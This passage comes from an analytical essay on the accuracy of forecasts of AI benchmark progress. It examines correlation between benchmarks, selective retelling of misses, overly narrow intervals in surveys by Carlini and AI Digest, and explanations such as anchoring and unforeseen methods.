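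A standard formula shows what correlation does to a sample. If every pair of n results has the same correlation ρ, the average of the results is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks are worth 1.7 independent results. Adding more benchmarks from the same year hardly helps, because with that correlation even a thousand would be worth no more than two. New years add much more information than new tests do.

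Forecasting errors may be less correlated across benchmarks than scores are. The 2025 errors ranged from −0.5 on SWE-bench Verified to +1.0 on Cybench, but they would have been similar if a single surprise about the pace of AI had driven all the results. Some surprises were specific to one benchmark, such as the outdated Cybench record and the faulty SWE-bench problems.

### The misses that people remember

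The MATH forecast is famous because it missed. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 90% intervals still has a 65% chance of at least one miss, and will seem unreliable if people retell only the worst one. Steinhardt's second review, *AI forecasting two years in*, has a similar problem because it left out the more accurate vision forecasts.

Lifland made a similar point in 2022, when a commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* argued that since all the forecasts had been wrong in the same direction, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than people expected. Lifland replied that nobody should change their mind too much over a few data points, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions had found weak evidence of the opposite error. But he thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average question in that analysis.

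The best protection against this kind of selection is to choose the questions in advance and score all of them. Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy (2023) comes closest to this. On its benchmark questions, coverage was 14 points below the nominal level, compared with 40 points in the first year of Steinhardt's contest. In this fuller set, the intervals were still too narrow and most results were still above the forecasts, but both problems look much milder.

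Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that in 2016, 352 AI experts gave 90% intervals for when AI would reach various milestones, and that by 2023 they had been wrong only once. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of scores. The experts were forecasting dates, and if an interval ends in the future, it is too early to know whether the milestone will arrive after it.

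### Narrow ranges before any results

We can sometimes tell that a group's intervals are too narrow without waiting for the results. In November 2024, the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini put about 30 questions to readers of his website in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). He thought that people with confident opinions about AI should commit to predictions that could turn out wrong. Readers answered half the questions with a probability and the other half with a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

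For one question, readers gave a range for the percentage of other participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, pointed out that at most half of the readers could be right, whatever happened, because their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no single value lay inside more than half of them. Any reader could have given a range of 0 to 100, which was certain to contain the result.

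The argument works because the true answer cannot fall inside more ranges than the value that the most ranges contain. If that value falls inside 50% of the ranges, coverage on the question is at most 50%, against a nominal level of 90%.

This evidence is only about width. If every reader moved their range up by the same amount, the ranges would overlap as much as before, and still at most half could be right. For more than half to be right, the readers would have to give wider ranges or agree more about the centre. The MATH miss is harder to interpret, because either widening the interval or raising its centre would have brought the result inside it.

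However, a single question can't prove overconfidence, because calibrated people can disagree on it, and half of them can miss it, as long as their ranges contain the answer often enough on other questions. Carlini wrote that the overconfidence was consistent across all his questions. For example, some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, a range he considered very narrow. Another reader answered $2 billion to $20 trillion.

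Some of the ranges were also too low. On the programming question, a few readers put even their upper bound below 50%. Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 would already have finished in the top half of some contests, so those ranges were probably wrong when people submitted them.

Carlini's survey began within a week of the AI Digest survey, whose respondents' intervals had good coverage. Both surveys drew on people who follow AI online, but Carlini asked about 2027 and 2030, while AI Digest asked about the end of the following year. People disagree more about the distant future, and they may not widen their intervals enough to account for that. The difference in coverage could also come from the questions, since AI Digest gave its respondents detailed background notes and current scores.

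Overly narrow ranges are also common outside AI, where underestimating AI progress can't explain them. Qin and Andriushchenko tested language models on questions about subjects such as the silver market and the death toll of a plane crash. The models could search about 320,000 news articles before answering, but the best model's 90% intervals contained the correct answer only 79.1% of the time.

The models gave wider intervals when their central estimates were further off, but the intervals were still too narrow. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. Benchmark percentages are small numbers, so the shortfall might be smaller for them. Human forecasters may also set intervals differently, so this is only indirect evidence about the crowds of 2021 and 2025.

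### Why the forecasts missed

One explanation is that forecasters anchored, keeping their forecasts too close to the current score. If so, their median forecasts should imply only part of the gain that followed. The table shows the gain implied by each median as a share of the actual gain, both in log-odds.

| Forecast | Starting score | Share of the gain anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 26% |
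| MMLU, June 2022 | about 50% | 39% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 52% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% | 144% |

This explanation fits the 2021 forecasts well but the 2025 forecasts less well. Anchoring can also push forecasts too high if the starting figure is inflated. The AI Futures Project scenario, which overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, started from 72%, close to the o3 score that the AI Digest organisers had rejected. Epoch AI noticed that some of the survey's lower forecasts on this benchmark seemed to start from 55%, the figure respondents saw before the organisers updated the page.

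The o3 announcement is the closest thing to an experiment on anchoring. In Binksmith and colleagues' survey, the error of the median on FrontierMath went from about +1.7 before the announcement to about −0.4 after it. But o3 was also evidence of a better method, so anyone reasoning well would have raised their forecast too. To isolate anchoring, a survey would have to show different starting scores to randomly chosen groups, and none of these did.

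Unforeseen methods account for the largest errors more directly. The errors of +1.9 on MATH and +1.7 on FrontierMath both came soon after each benchmark appeared, when scores were still close to zero, and followed a specific technical advance. The surprise on OSWorld was that a system can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface, which probably few people knew. Some respondents had given low forecasts because language models were poor at interpreting images of a screen.

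Forecasters can widen their intervals to allow for methods that nobody has thought of yet. Lifland's intervals on numerical questions were too narrow, although almost all his most confident yes-or-no forecasts were right. He suggested adding to each forecast a second, much broader probability curve, with a small weight, to cover whatever he had not considered.

This helps in a different way from widening the whole interval. A bell curve in log-odds for the 2021 MATH forecast, centred on 12.7% with its 95th percentile at 20%, gives a score above 50.3% a chance of about one in 500 million. If a fifth of the probability goes to a broad curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.5, that chance rises to about one in 50, but the 95th percentile rises only to 29%. The log score would have been far better, but the result would still have counted as a miss, so coverage alone can't show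 whether a forecaster has fixed this problem.

The forecast horizon cannot explain why 2025 went better than 2022, since both sets of forecasts looked about a year ahead. Most of the 2021 crowd's error on MATH was already present in the first year, with errors of +1.9 for 2022, +2.2 for 2023 and at least +2.8 for 2025.

Some forecasters may have learned from the early misses. After the MATH result, Lifland moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years after AI reached the gold standard in 2025. But Hypermind's median for MMLU was 0.4 too low in the first round and 0.9 too low in the second.

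The 2025 survey also attracted people who expected rapid progress, which could have improved the forecasts even if no one had learned anything. The evidence from the survey is mixed. According to AI Futures Project, members of its staff, who expect very fast progress, did particularly well on Cybench. But Jonas Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they forecast too much progress. Across all respondents, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark results no more accurately than the rest.

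These comparisons rule out a longer forecast period as the cause of the difference between 2022 and 2025, and they are strong evidence against a fixed upward correction. They can't distinguish between learning, a more optimistic group of respondents and a more predictable year as explanations, because the people, benchmarks and forecasting software all changed between the two sets. Distinguishing between them would require the same forecasters to answer similar questions over several years, along with a comparison group new to the subject.
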